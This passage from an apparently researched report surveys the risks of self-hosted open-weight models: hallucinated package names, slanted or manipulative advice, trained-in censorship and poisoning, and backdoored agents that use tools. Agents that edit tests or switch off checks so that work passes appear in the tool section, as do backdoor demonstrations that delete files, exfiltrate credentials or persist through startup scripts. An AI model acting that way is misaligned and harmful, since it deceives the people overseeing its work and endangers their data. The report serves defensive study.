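GPT-5.4-mini has the highest mention rate but the lowest answer rate, largely because it often gave no usable code. Excluding those responses, its answer rate would be about 3.1% (2.15% / 0.6849).

The gap between open and commercial models has disappeared in this test, as DeepSeek's mention rate doesn't differ significantly from Gemini's or GPT's. But DeepSeek is the only open-weight model tested, and Churilov used the company's online service. The service sometimes identified the model as DeepSeek V4 Flash, so some answers may not have come from V3.2. Churilov didn't test small models or the compressed copies people run at home.

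The programming language made more difference than the choice of model. DeepSeek's answer rate was 4.68% for Python and 0.81% for JavaScript. The type of question also mattered. Mention rates were about 2% to 3% for the Stack Overflow questions and about 5% for the questions a model had written.

The questions have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower the rates. Churilov also searched only for the most common installation commands and may have missed some invented packages. On the other hand, some correct but unusual Python code may still count as an error, because a module's name can differ from its package's name.

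### Names that all five models invent

All five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' models at once, so a model's owner can't protect themselves just by switching models.

Attackers can't register every name, because an organisation controls the prefix of four of the JavaScript names and PyPI blocks some of the Python names. More than half of the 104 names differ by one character from the name of a registered package. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned the same informal names from the same tutorials, or that they apply the same naming conventions too broadly.

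Over about six months, somebody registered 25 (1.1%) of the 2,282 different names that the models had invented. One package contained malware, and npm removed it. Another was empty, and the publisher of a third package described it as a reservation. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22.

Churilov's list of shared names was public by mistake from April 30 to November 7, which made it possible to test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. During that time, somebody registered one of the 104 names on the current list and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. The main statistical comparison also found no effect, but it was small and could reliably have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10.5%.

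The models also suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. npm has put harmless placeholders at 13 of these names. The other ten were Python packages that no longer exist. Churilov considers names with such a history natural targets for slopsquatting.

### What to expect from 10,000 answers

Suppose a company runs DeepSeek V3.2 on its own server and asks it 10,000 programming questions. At the measured rate, the number of answers with an invented name is

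10,000 × 2.66% = 266.

If somebody has registered 1% of the invented names, the number of answers that point to a package that now exists is

266 × 1% ≈ 3.

This assumes that each of the 266 answers contains one invented name and that models produce the registered names as often as the others. It also assumes that the company's copy behaves like the online service and that the company asks questions like Churilov's, half about Python and half about JavaScript. A company that works only in Python should expect about 468 answers with an invented name and five that lead to an existing package.

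Most of the three packages are probably harmless, since ordinary developers also choose plausible names and researchers reserve names to protect people. This is a guess, because nobody inspected 22 of the 25 registered packages. If all 22 were harmless, the expected number of answers leading to malware would be 266 × 1/2,282 ≈ 0.12, or one in about 86,000 answers. If all 22 were malicious, the number would be 266 × 23/2,282 ≈ 2.7. In either case, somebody would still have to install the package.

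The number could grow over time because downloaded weights don't change, so the model will keep inventing the same names while more people register them. If people registered 1% of the names every six months, 4% would be taken after two years, and about eleven of the 10,000 answers would point to an existing package, assuming the registries removed none.

The calculation leaves out packages that already existed when the model recommended them, including any that attackers had registered. Churilov's method doesn't count those names as invented, even if the model got another package's name wrong.

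### Smaller models on local machines

*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a model that fits on a laptop, though the tests ran through an online service. Of the 300 Python requests, 105 were designed to lead the model to invent something. The model got one retry if a detector found a suspicious package in its answer, and it failed both attempts on 28.7% of the requests. The rate was 0% to 10% for routine programming and 40% to 73% for the most leading requests, so the 28.7% average mainly reflects the mix of requests and isn't comparable with Churilov's figures.

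A larger model from the same family is a poor backup. When the small model failed, the researchers passed the request to Llama 3.3 70B, which produced a clean answer in only 14 of 85 cases.

Raj and Sahu report that 90 of the 179 package references flagged by the detector were to packages that exist on PyPI. They describe these as squats or low-quality lookalikes, but many may have been correct code. A program that uses the image library Pillow has to contain the line `import PIL`, and the detector flagged "pil" 36 times. The detector could translate an import name into the package's name, but only if PyPI had no package under the import name. "pil" and five other names that are correct in import lines account for 54 of the 90 flags on existing packages.

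The danger arises when somebody uses an import name in an installation command. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of "tabula", which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The right package is "tabula-py". The package called "tabula" on PyPI isn't malicious, but it formats text tables and was last released in 2012. Checking that the package exists would not catch the mistake.

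Hillah and colleagues found much lower rates on realistic tasks. They collected 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models, including the open-weight Codestral and CodeLlama, which they ran locally. After accounting for differences between import names and package names, they found almost no invented packages in the answers to realistic questions. They consider slopsquatting a rare risk that arises mostly with obscure libraries.

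Older small models can do much worse. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B had a rate of 11.6% in one of the tests in *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The rate fell to zero when the model could complete an installation command only with names from an approved list. The owner of a self-hosted model can apply the same restriction.

### Placeholders registered by researchers

The best-known slopsquatting case caused no harm. Models kept recommending "huggingface-cli" when the right package was "huggingface_hub", so the security researcher Bar Lanyado registered the wrong name on PyPI with an empty package. It was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months, according to Root.cz, and Alibaba copied the mistaken install command into the documentation of one of its projects. An attacker who registered that name could have reached many machines, though the download count isn't a count of individual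 people.

In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered the package name "react-codeshift" on npm. A model had apparently merged the names of two real tools, "jscodeshift" and "react-codemod". In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the mistake to a single upload of model-written instructions for coding agents in October 2025. Copying had spread the mistake to 237 repositories, and nobody had noticed that the package didn't exist.

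Eriksen's harmless placeholder was downloaded about 74 times on the first day and between one and four times on each of the next five days. He attributes the first day's downloads to automatic copying and security scanners. He thinks the later ones came from agents following the instructions, which is plausible, but the download counts don't identify who or what downloaded it.

### Has anyone used slopsquatting in an attack?

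The most prominent candidate is PhantomRaven, a series of npm packages that began to appear in August 2025. Koi Security reported 126 packages with over 86,000 downloads. The packages contained only a harmless script, but each listed a web address as a dependency. During installation, npm fetched more code from that address and ran it. That code sent email addresses and details of the computer and its build systems to a server.

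Whether this was an attack is disputed. Misal and Raj (2026), writing for Endor Labs in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, identified 88 more packages. Koi Security had written that the packages stole passwords and access tokens, but Misal and Raj found that no secrets appear to have left the victims' machines. The packages' author told Endor Labs that the aim was to show organisations their weaknesses, possibly in return for rewards. Endor Labs softened its wording, though it had pointed out that the code collected more than such a demonstration needs, gave no sign of being research and came from frequently changing accounts.

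The evidence linking the names to language models is also weak. Koi Security claims that the attack uses names that models make up and that some victims followed AI recommendations, but it reports no test in which a model produced the names. Many are the names of real packages without their prefix, such as "unused-imports" for "eslint-plugin-unused-imports". People make that mistake too, and Misal and Raj themselves describe some of the names as a bet that developers would leave out the prefix.

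The malware in Churilov's data is better evidence in one respect, because a model had invented the name before somebody registered it. But the attacker may have thought of the name independently. Churchill writes that an engineer at the software company Softjourn almost installed malware under a name that a coding agent had invented. That account is second-hand and doesn't name the package, so outsiders can't check it.

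Researchers have also demonstrated the attack from start to finish. They ran code through popular AI assistants by registering names that the assistants invented, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*.

### Invented web addresses

Models also invent web addresses, and a false download page can do the same damage as a false package. For *Phantom Squatting*, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, asked two models 685,339 questions about 913 brands and collected 2.1 million addresses. It confirmed that 13,229 of them, about 0.6%, were malicious, and found roughly 250,000 invented domains that nobody had registered.

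In one case, the team predicted a domain 23 days before an attacker used it for a phishing kit, a ready-made imitation of a company's website. Models and attackers can therefore arrive at the same name, but the attacker may not have got it from a model, since anyone imitating a brand would look for a plausible address. The 0.6% is not a rate for ordinary use, because the questions exploited known weaknesses of the models. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against such sites.

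The security company Netcraft found at least five developers who had copied malicious code into their own public projects, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI tools could be putting users at risk*. Some of those projects showed signs that the developers had used AI coding tools.

### When the trainer chooses the package

In slopsquatting, the attacker has to use whatever names the model invents. Someone who trains the model, or alters a copy of it, can instead choose a package name, register it and teach the model to recommend it.

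The laboratory demonstrations described earlier suggest that an attacker could easily make a model recommend a malicious package. Mada's altered models reliably added a fixed line to the code they wrote, and a package name is also a short, fixed piece of text. The altered chat templates made models insert links chosen by the attacker, which is closer to supplying a false download address. Neither experiment tested package recommendations or whether people would install what the model suggested.

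Planted recommendations could be far more frequent than accidental ones. If a model recommended its trainer's package in 5% of 10,000 answers, the package would appear 500 times, compared with the three or so accidental references to existing packages in the DeepSeek example. Checking that the package exists wouldn't help, nor would restricting the model to registered names. The trainer could also publish a useful package, let it build a good reputation and add the malicious code in a later update.

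But a package name is easier to notice than a subtle coding mistake. If the recommendation appeared in 5% of relevant answers, a tester who collected 100 such answers would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4% chance of seeing it at least once. The tester would still have to recognise the package as suspicious among many legitimate ones, and the model could be trained to recommend it only in response to a trigger that the test might not include.

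Investigators can also check the registry's records, which show when the package appeared and which account published it. A trainer who planted the name would normally register it before releasing the model, since otherwise a stranger could take it first. A package that appeared months after the release is therefore more likely to be ordinary slopsquatting, although a patient trainer could wait on purpose. If only one model recommends the name, that is weak evidence of planting, because 81% of the invented names in Spracklen and colleagues' study were each produced by only one model.

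Once somebody reports the malicious package, the registry can remove it. The model's weights can't be recalled, but removing the package makes the recommendation harmless in every copy of the model, at least for new installations. A false download address can be disabled in a similar way, because the attacker has to keep the domain registered and the company that manages it can shut it down.

A trainer could avoid these problems by teaching the model to recommend an old version of a genuine package with a publicly known vulnerability. The trainer wouldn't need an account or a malicious upload. The recommendation would also look like outdated knowledge, since all ten models in the study of library versions mentioned earlier recommended vulnerable versions without anyone intending it. But installing the old version doesn't give the trainer access to anything. The trainer would still have to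 find a program that uses it, reach that program and exploit the flaw before somebody updated the package.

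## Can a model's advice be slanted without the user noticing?

Slanted advice can work without most people noticing, at least in experiments. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of a set of e-books as sponsored, then had people choose one with a chatbot's help. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote the sponsored books and hide the promotion, 40.7% of participants chose one, about twice the 20% expected by chance. Only 14.6% reported noticing any bias.

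The slant in that experiment came from a prompt rather than the model's weights. Other researchers have trained false medical facts and political censorship into models, but they measured the models' answers and did not test whether those answers affected people's decisions.

### Four kinds of slant

Suppose a firm asks a self-hosted model which of six suppliers should provide its pumps. The answer could favour one of them in several ways:

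- False statement: the answer claims that a rival's pump failed a safety test, although it passed.
- Selective omission: every sentence is true, but the answer leaves out the favoured supplier's recent product recall.
- Slanted ranking: the descriptions are accurate, but the favoured supplier comes first although another is just as good.
- Persuasion fitted to the user: the manager's prompt mentions an expensive breakdown, so the answer dwells on the favoured supplier's warranty.

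A firm that asks a model to compare suppliers can catch a false statement about a safety test by looking up the test. Slanted omissions and rankings are harder to catch because any short answer leaves out most facts and some supplier has to come first. Each answer can be defensible even if hundreds of them together show an unjustified pattern, and a single user rarely sees enough answers to notice it.

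It is unclear how much more persuasive a message becomes when it is tailored to the user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study that found messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small effects.

### A supplier that wins the near-ties

Suppose somebody has trained the model to favour one supplier, Northgate, whenever two bids are almost equally good. The firm loses little on each purchase, and it won't receive a bad pump that would reveal the slant. Northgate could still gain a lot. If 1,000 firms use the same weights, each makes 50 comparisons a year involving Northgate, and 10% of those are near-ties, there are 5,000 near-ties a year. An even-handed model would give Northgate half of those contracts, so a model that gives it all of them adds 2,500 contracts a year.

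If the firm knew which comparisons were near-ties, six would be enough to reveal a model that always chose Northgate. An even-handed model would favour the same side six times in a row with a probability of only 2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 3%. For a weaker preference, let p be the share of comparisons that Northgate wins. With the same 5% false-alarm limit and 80% power as in the earlier calculation for insecure code, the number of comparisons needed is

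n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)².

But the firm usually doesn't know which comparisons are near-ties. If 10% are near-ties and Northgate wins half of the rest, a model that picks Northgate in every near-tie raises Northgate's overall share only to 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 55%.

| Share of near-ties that Northgate wins | Near-ties needed, if the firm can identify them | Comparisons needed, if it can't |
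|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | about 780 |
| 70% | 47 | about 4,900 |
| 60% | 194 | about 19,600 |

At 50 comparisons a year, 780 would take nearly 16 years. Even then, a 55% share might only mean that Northgate makes slightly better bids.

The firm can get an answer much faster by inventing 200 pairs of bids that are identical except for the supplier's name, alternating which name comes first, and counting how often the model prefers Northgate. That would be enough to detect a 60% preference, and it costs almost nothing on a self-hosted model. But the firm has to include Northgate among the names and reproduce any other condition that triggers the slant. A preference also wouldn't prove that anyone planted it, because a model may favour a name that was often praised in its training data.

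### How far chatbots can move people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough measurements of AI persuasion. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

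The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

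In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months. The persuaders also argued for a position in a conversation about that position, so the results show that people can be persuaded but don't establish whether they would miss a hidden aim. All the AI persuaders were proprietary models that nobody can download.

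Salvi and colleagues' book experiment comes closer to the problem of self-hosted models, because two of its five models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B, have open weights. They found no significant differences between the five models. They also compared several kinds of promotion:

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
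| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, without labels | 61.2% |

Position alone had little effect here, although earlier work on search engines reported much larger effects. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, cite a 2015 finding that biased search results could shift voting preferences by up to 80% in some groups. The results don't contradict each other, because choosing a novel is a very different task from choosing between two unfamiliar politicians.

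When they weren't told to hide the promotion, the chatbots added caveats to unsponsored books far more often than to sponsored ones (a difference of 55 percentage points) and more often described the unsponsored ones flatly (42 points). These two patterns were the strongest predictors that a participant would choose a sponsored book, stronger than the order of the books, but the researchers didn't vary them separately and so can't show that they caused the choice. The chatbots rarely made things up. Salvi and colleagues compare the method to "selective neglect".

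In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested advice that was bad for the user. Their 233 participants discussed hypothetical decisions with an assistant. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and some assistants had instructions to steer people covertly towards a harmful one. In the results section, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of financial decisions with such an assistant and in 28.3% with a neutral one. The abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, which is still a large difference. For emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend, the shares were 42.3% and 12.8%.

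Most participants didn't seem to realise they had been manipulated. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% called the manipulative assistant helpful, and 13.2% mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked. Giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics didn't significantly increase participants' harmful choices. But people might be more careful with their own money.

A writing assistant can influence people without giving advice. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant configured to argue for one side, and it shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports the same effect in two experiments with 2,582 people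 in total. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

### Slant trained into a model

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025) inserted false medical information into a popular training dataset and found that even a small amount could produce a harmful model. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted a false medical fact into an already trained model, and the error spread to its answers to related questions.

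Ordinary tests may not reveal that a model has been altered to give slanted advice. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on poisoned medical data, and it scored about as well as clean versions on standard medical tests. GPT-4o isn't an open-weight model, but an attacker can also alter an open one and publish it. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* mentions PoisonGPT, an open model altered to state false facts and uploaded to Hugging Face as a demonstration.

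Political censorship is just as easy to add. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores barely fell. The censorship also spread to political topics that the 30 examples didn't cover, so a tester might find it without guessing the exact subject.

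The experiments divide as follows:

| Work | Source of the slant | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Prompt | Opinions and donations |
| Salvi and colleagues | Prompt | Choice of a book |
| Sabour and colleagues | Prompt | Hypothetical decisions |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Configured writing assistant | Writing and opinions |
| Alber and colleagues | Poisoned training data | The model's answers |
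| Han and colleagues | Altered model | The model's answers |
| Naseh and colleagues, Taiwan test | Added training examples | The model's answers |

The planted behaviours were false facts and censored answers, which are easier to find than a slight preference between suppliers. None of these researchers trained a model to favour one option when two were almost equally good. Such a preference is probably no harder to train than the behaviours that the altered models described earlier learned, such as adding a line of code or mislabelling email, but this is an inference.

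### DeepSeek's censorship in a private copy

Naseh and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 censors political questions about China even when people run the weights privately. They counted an answer as censored if R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and then either refused or gave a stock answer favourable to China. On a balanced set of 2,880 questions about 96 sensitive topics, R1 censored more than 90% of the questions on 86 topics and every question on 66 of them.

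The paper also includes a larger collection of 10,030 prompts, chosen because R1 censored them and three other models would answer them. This selection means the collection can't show how often R1 censors prompts in general, but it is more useful for comparing versions. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model behind R1, censored 13.4% of the same prompts. Six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 (trained on its answers) censored 0.15% to 0.30%. People with an ordinary laptop are more likely to run one of these smaller models than the full R1.

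In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested DeepSeek's R1, an updated R1 and V3.1. These models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The rates were still low for V3.1, the newest of the three. It agreed with such narratives in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

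The announcement quotes the US commerce secretary saying "American AI dominates", so the agency had a stake in the result. But other researchers also find a large gap. CEIAS describes a 2026 study in which Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of 145 politically sensitive questions, while Western models refused 0% to 3%.

Language matters for other Chinese models too. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot's open-weight model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. These figures can't be compared with the ones for V3.1 because CAISI used a larger set of questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) gives no censorship results, so it doesn't show whether the pattern holds for DeepSeek's latest large model.

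### Open censorship and hidden slant

If R1 refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, the user knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere. The policy behind the refusal isn't secret either. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, explains that shaping public opinion is an official aim of the Chinese Communist Party. Covert manipulation, by contrast, hides its aim and gives the user an answer that seems complete.

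Colville and colleagues distinguish censorship, which withholds information, from "information guidance", which also selects what the user is told. The same model can do both. They tested models from ten companies, including products built on Chinese models, and found some guidance in all of them. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* gives an example in which a user asked Kimi to recommend programmes that preserve Uyghur culture and was steered towards an initiative linked to Hong Kong and mainland China. According to Cook, Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported that DeepSeek "conceals key information" on Estonian security. A user who doesn't know the subject could easily miss either kind of slant.

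Whether modified copies keep the slant is disputed. Colville and colleagues report that guidance survived in versions of DeepSeek that volunteers had altered to stop refusing. But Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a distilled model that acknowledged evidence of Uyghur detention camps, although the DeepSeek model it came from had denied that any existed. These reports can both be true, because removing refusals leaves most of a model's other behavior in place, while distillation starts from a different model. Naseh and colleagues found low rates for distilled models, but they counted only refusals and stock answers, so they would have missed a subtler slant. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency paid for Colville and colleagues' study, which is qualitative and gives no rate.

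A model can also pick up a slant that its developer didn't intend. Fortune (2026) describes research that found more than three million documents linked to Chinese propaganda in CulturaX, an open training dataset. Several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. Memorising a phrase doesn't necessarily affect a model's opinions, but the result shows that state media reaches American models too.

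### Models as reviewers and summarisers

Companies also use models to approve code, grade applications and summarize long reports. Slanted output can do more harm there than in a chat, because people use the model to avoid reading the original. The BadSeek demonstration described earlier planted this kind of slant in a model, which labelled all email from one domain as safe.

A model that reviews code can approve a bad program without anyone noticing, because the program's author is pleased and the program goes into use. Rejecting a good program attracts more attention, since the author complains and somebody looks again. A model trained to approve bad code would therefore draw few complaints. The firm using it could test it with programs that contain known flaws, but the model might pass that test and still approve flawed code from one particular contributor.

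A summariser that drops warnings is hard to catch for the same reason. Suppose a safety manager reads summaries of 200 inspection reports, and one summary leaves out a cracked valve. If she opens the full report only when a summary mentions a problem, she will never open the report on that valve. If she compares ten random summaries with the originals, she has a 5% chance (10 in 200) of picking the faulty summary. To raise that chance to 95%, she would have to check 190, and the summaries would save her almost no work.

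Keeping a person in charge of the final decision may not help much against slanted advice. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people classified images of tissue samples with advice from a fictitious AI system that made noticeable errors. People adopted the system's bias and repeated its errors when they later worked without it. The task was a simulated diagnosis, so the results are only indirect evidence about language models that review code or summarise reports.

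### Can't users check other sources?

Users of a self-hosted model can still open a browser on another device, phone a colleague or ask a different model. If they do, a slanted answer is one opinion among several. None of the persuasion experiments properly tested the effect of consulting other sources. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books online, which probably made the chatbots more influential than they would be in ordinary shopping.

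Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up offers some support for the objection. Most of the AI's influence on participants' opinions disappeared over the following months, when they had time to read other things. Forgetting could also explain this, since the researchers didn't measure what people read. The loss of influence also doesn't undo what a user has already done, such as signing a contract on the day of the conversation.

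People also need a reason to check. In the book experiment, more than five in six participants didn't notice the promotion when the chatbot concealed it. Knowing about the promotion didn't protect people much either, since over half chose a sponsored book despite the warning and labels. After learning which books were sponsored, most participants who had preferred their book to a $1 bonus still kept it, perhaps because they liked it.

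Checking works best against false statements. A doctor can compare a drug dose with a reference work, and Alber and colleagues built an algorithm that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. An omission is harder to check because the user has to know what is missing. Asking an unrelated source the original question before showing it the first answer, then comparing the two answers, can help. A second model that ranked the same six pump suppliers might mention a recall that the first one left out. But if the two models only ranked nearly equal suppliers differently, the firm would have no reason to suspect a slant.

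## What changes when the model can use tools?

Most of the harm described so far requires a person to install a package, deploy a program or believe a recommendation. A harness can act on the model's output automatically, so it may change files or send data before anyone reads that output. Researchers have trained small open-weight models to exploit this. In the best-measured experiment, an altered coding agent carried out a hidden harmful action in up to 96.2% of trials.

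### One pass through the agent loop

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, put the cycle of tool calls described earlier into formal terms. Let cₖ be the context at step k, which holds the standing instructions, the list of tools and everything that has happened so far. Then

aₖ = f(cₖ ; θ)

oₖ = E(aₖ)

cₖ₊₁ = cₖ + aₖ + oₖ.

Here f is the model with weights θ, and aₖ is its output. E is the part of the harness that executes a tool call, and oₖ is the result. The plus signs mean that the harness adds the new text to the end of the context.

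Suppose the developer from the earlier example installs a harness and asks the agent to make the order-lookup page pass its tests:

1. The model outputs a call to run the tests. The harness runs them and adds the error message, which says that a package is missing.
2. The model outputs a call to install a package. The harness starts the package manager and adds its report.
3. The model outputs a change to the page's code, and the harness writes it to the file.
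4. The model outputs another call to run the tests. They pass, and the model writes a short summary for the developer.

In a bare chat window, the developer would have typed the installation command and pasted in the code, and could have noticed a mistake at either step. The agent does both, so the developer may read only the summary unless the harness prompts for approval along the way.

By the earlier estimate, roughly three of 10,000 answers from DeepSeek V3.2 pointed to a package that somebody had registered under an invented name. A person still had to install the package, but an agent that installs whatever its own code requires would install all three.

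Tools can also help the model correct its mistakes. When an invented package doesn't exist, the installation fails, and the error message gives the model a chance to find the right name. But the model gets no such warning when a malicious package installs without an error or an insecure database query passes its tests.

With tools, a model can also carry out steps in the other harm channels that a person would otherwise have to take. An agent with access to a purchasing system can place an order based on its own slanted comparison of suppliers. An agent that can publish code can put the insecure page on the firm's server, though an attacker still has to find it.

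### The agent acts with its owner's permissions

Syros and colleagues note that a harness often has the same privileges as the person who started it. The operating system checks which account a command comes from, but not whether a person typed it or a harness issued it.

Those privileges usually go far beyond the task. The agent needs one folder to repair one web page, but the developer's account may also open other clients' projects, private keys and saved passwords. According to the consultancy Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software*, a developer's workstation holds source code, logged-in sessions, cloud credentials and links to the systems that build and deploy software. For some developers, those links reach live systems with sensitive data. A logged-in session is especially useful to an agent because it lets the agent act on a remote system without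 the password.

Attackers already value this access. On October 29, 2026, malicious versions of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. According to Thoughtworks, up to 5,000 users may have been affected. The harmful code was in the extension, not in any model's weights, but it ran where a coding agent runs.

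### Damage that needs no connection

A tool call can do a lot of harm on a machine that never contacts the outside world.

| Action | Connection needed | How damage follows |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or overwrite files | None | Work disappears at once |
| Weaken a security setting | None | An attacker who later reaches the software finds it easier to break into |
| Change a test | None | A faulty program passes and goes into use |
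| Leave a script that runs later | None to plant it | The script runs when somebody logs in or builds the project |
| Send data out | Outbound | Outsiders receive documents or passwords |
| Fetch code and run it | Outbound | The machine runs whatever the address supplies |

Deleted files are the most dramatic case but also the easiest to notice and repair. The firm can restore the folder if it keeps backups that the agent can't reach. A small change to a setting is harder to repair, because nobody notices it and every later backup includes it.

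An agent can easily make such a change by accident. Suppose a program fails because it can't verify a server's certificate. The quickest way to remove the error is to switch off the check, as Copilot's first version did in the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues. An agent can make that edit, see the error disappear and report success. Similarly, when a test fails, changing the test is sometimes easier than repairing the program.

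Syros and colleagues trained models to carry out three kinds of deliberate damage that differ in their need for a network connection. The first deletes the project the agent is working on and needs no connection. The second changes a file that runs whenever the user opens a command line, so that the computer sends every later command to an outside address. The agent can make this change while a laptop is offline, and the sending will start when the laptop next goes online. The third starts a program that waits for the attacker to connect from outside, but a home router or company firewall would normally block that connection.

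A network monitor that watches only the agent's working session would therefore miss the second kind entirely.

### How a machine described as offline can still send data

Organisations often call a machine offline when it can't open web pages. Data can still enter and leave it in other ways, because the machine usually has to exchange work with the rest of the organisation.

Email is the simplest way for an agent to send information out. A server without web access may still be allowed to send messages to the company's mail server, which delivers them anywhere. The agent's machine never contacts an outside address, so its connection log shows only ordinary internal traffic.

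A code repository, the shared store for a project's files, can also carry data out, though more slowly. An agent that saves its work there can also save a copied customer list, perhaps disguised as test data. If the company mirrors the repository to an outside hosting site, or gives contractors access to it, the list becomes available outside the company.

Build systems, which are servers that assemble and test a program whenever its code changes, make the path more powerful. They commonly have internet access to download packages, and they run scripts stored in the project. If an isolated agent edits one of those scripts, a connected server will run the edited version. The agent's machine stays isolated, but the harmful action happens on a server that may hold more passwords than the developer's laptop.

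An attack in November 2026 illustrates what code on such a server can reach. Someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the code copied stored credentials, read the settings of up to 300 other running programs and requested new access tokens from cloud services. Nobody has confirmed that the services issued any. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told the outlet that replacing the stored passwords isn't enough, because a build system that can request such tokens is itself a credential. The code in this attack came from a tampered package, but a script that an agent had changed would run with the same access if the build server allowed it.

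To find these paths, an owner has to identify which other machines automatically use what the agent writes, then do the same for each of those machines. If any chain reaches the internet, the agent has an outbound connection in the sense used here, even if data takes a day to get out.

### Two demonstrations with very small models

For the pharmaceutical assistant described earlier, Kaplan chose a Qwen model with just 0.5 billion weights so that he could train it on his desktop within minutes. About half of the training examples were ordinary conversations about drugs, so that only confidential data would trigger the hidden email.

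In Kaplan's example, the researcher asks for help with a section of a report. With a real email tool, the message would have contained the compound's code, its test results, the project's name and the word "confidential". The model's written reasoning mentioned the transfer, but many chat programs hide this reasoning from the user. Kaplan reports no success rate and calls the result "a deliberately weak little model".

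Kaplan uses the demonstration to criticise the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", a popular rule of thumb that an agent becomes dangerous when it combines private data, untrusted input and a way to send data out. Kaplan argues that maliciously altered weights and a tool that can send data out are enough. His example still needs private data, which the researcher typed into the prompt, but the altered weights replace the untrusted input. Keeping an agent away from web pages and strangers' documents therefore blocks the usual source of malicious instructions, but not instructions that came with the model.

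In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Goldberg describes a similar test at the company Chaos Labs. His team fine-tuned a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights and connected it to an unmodified copy of Pi, an open-source harness. The request "summarize today's meetings" triggered tool calls from the model that collected passwords, other credentials and a transcript of the session, and directed the harness to post them to an outside address.

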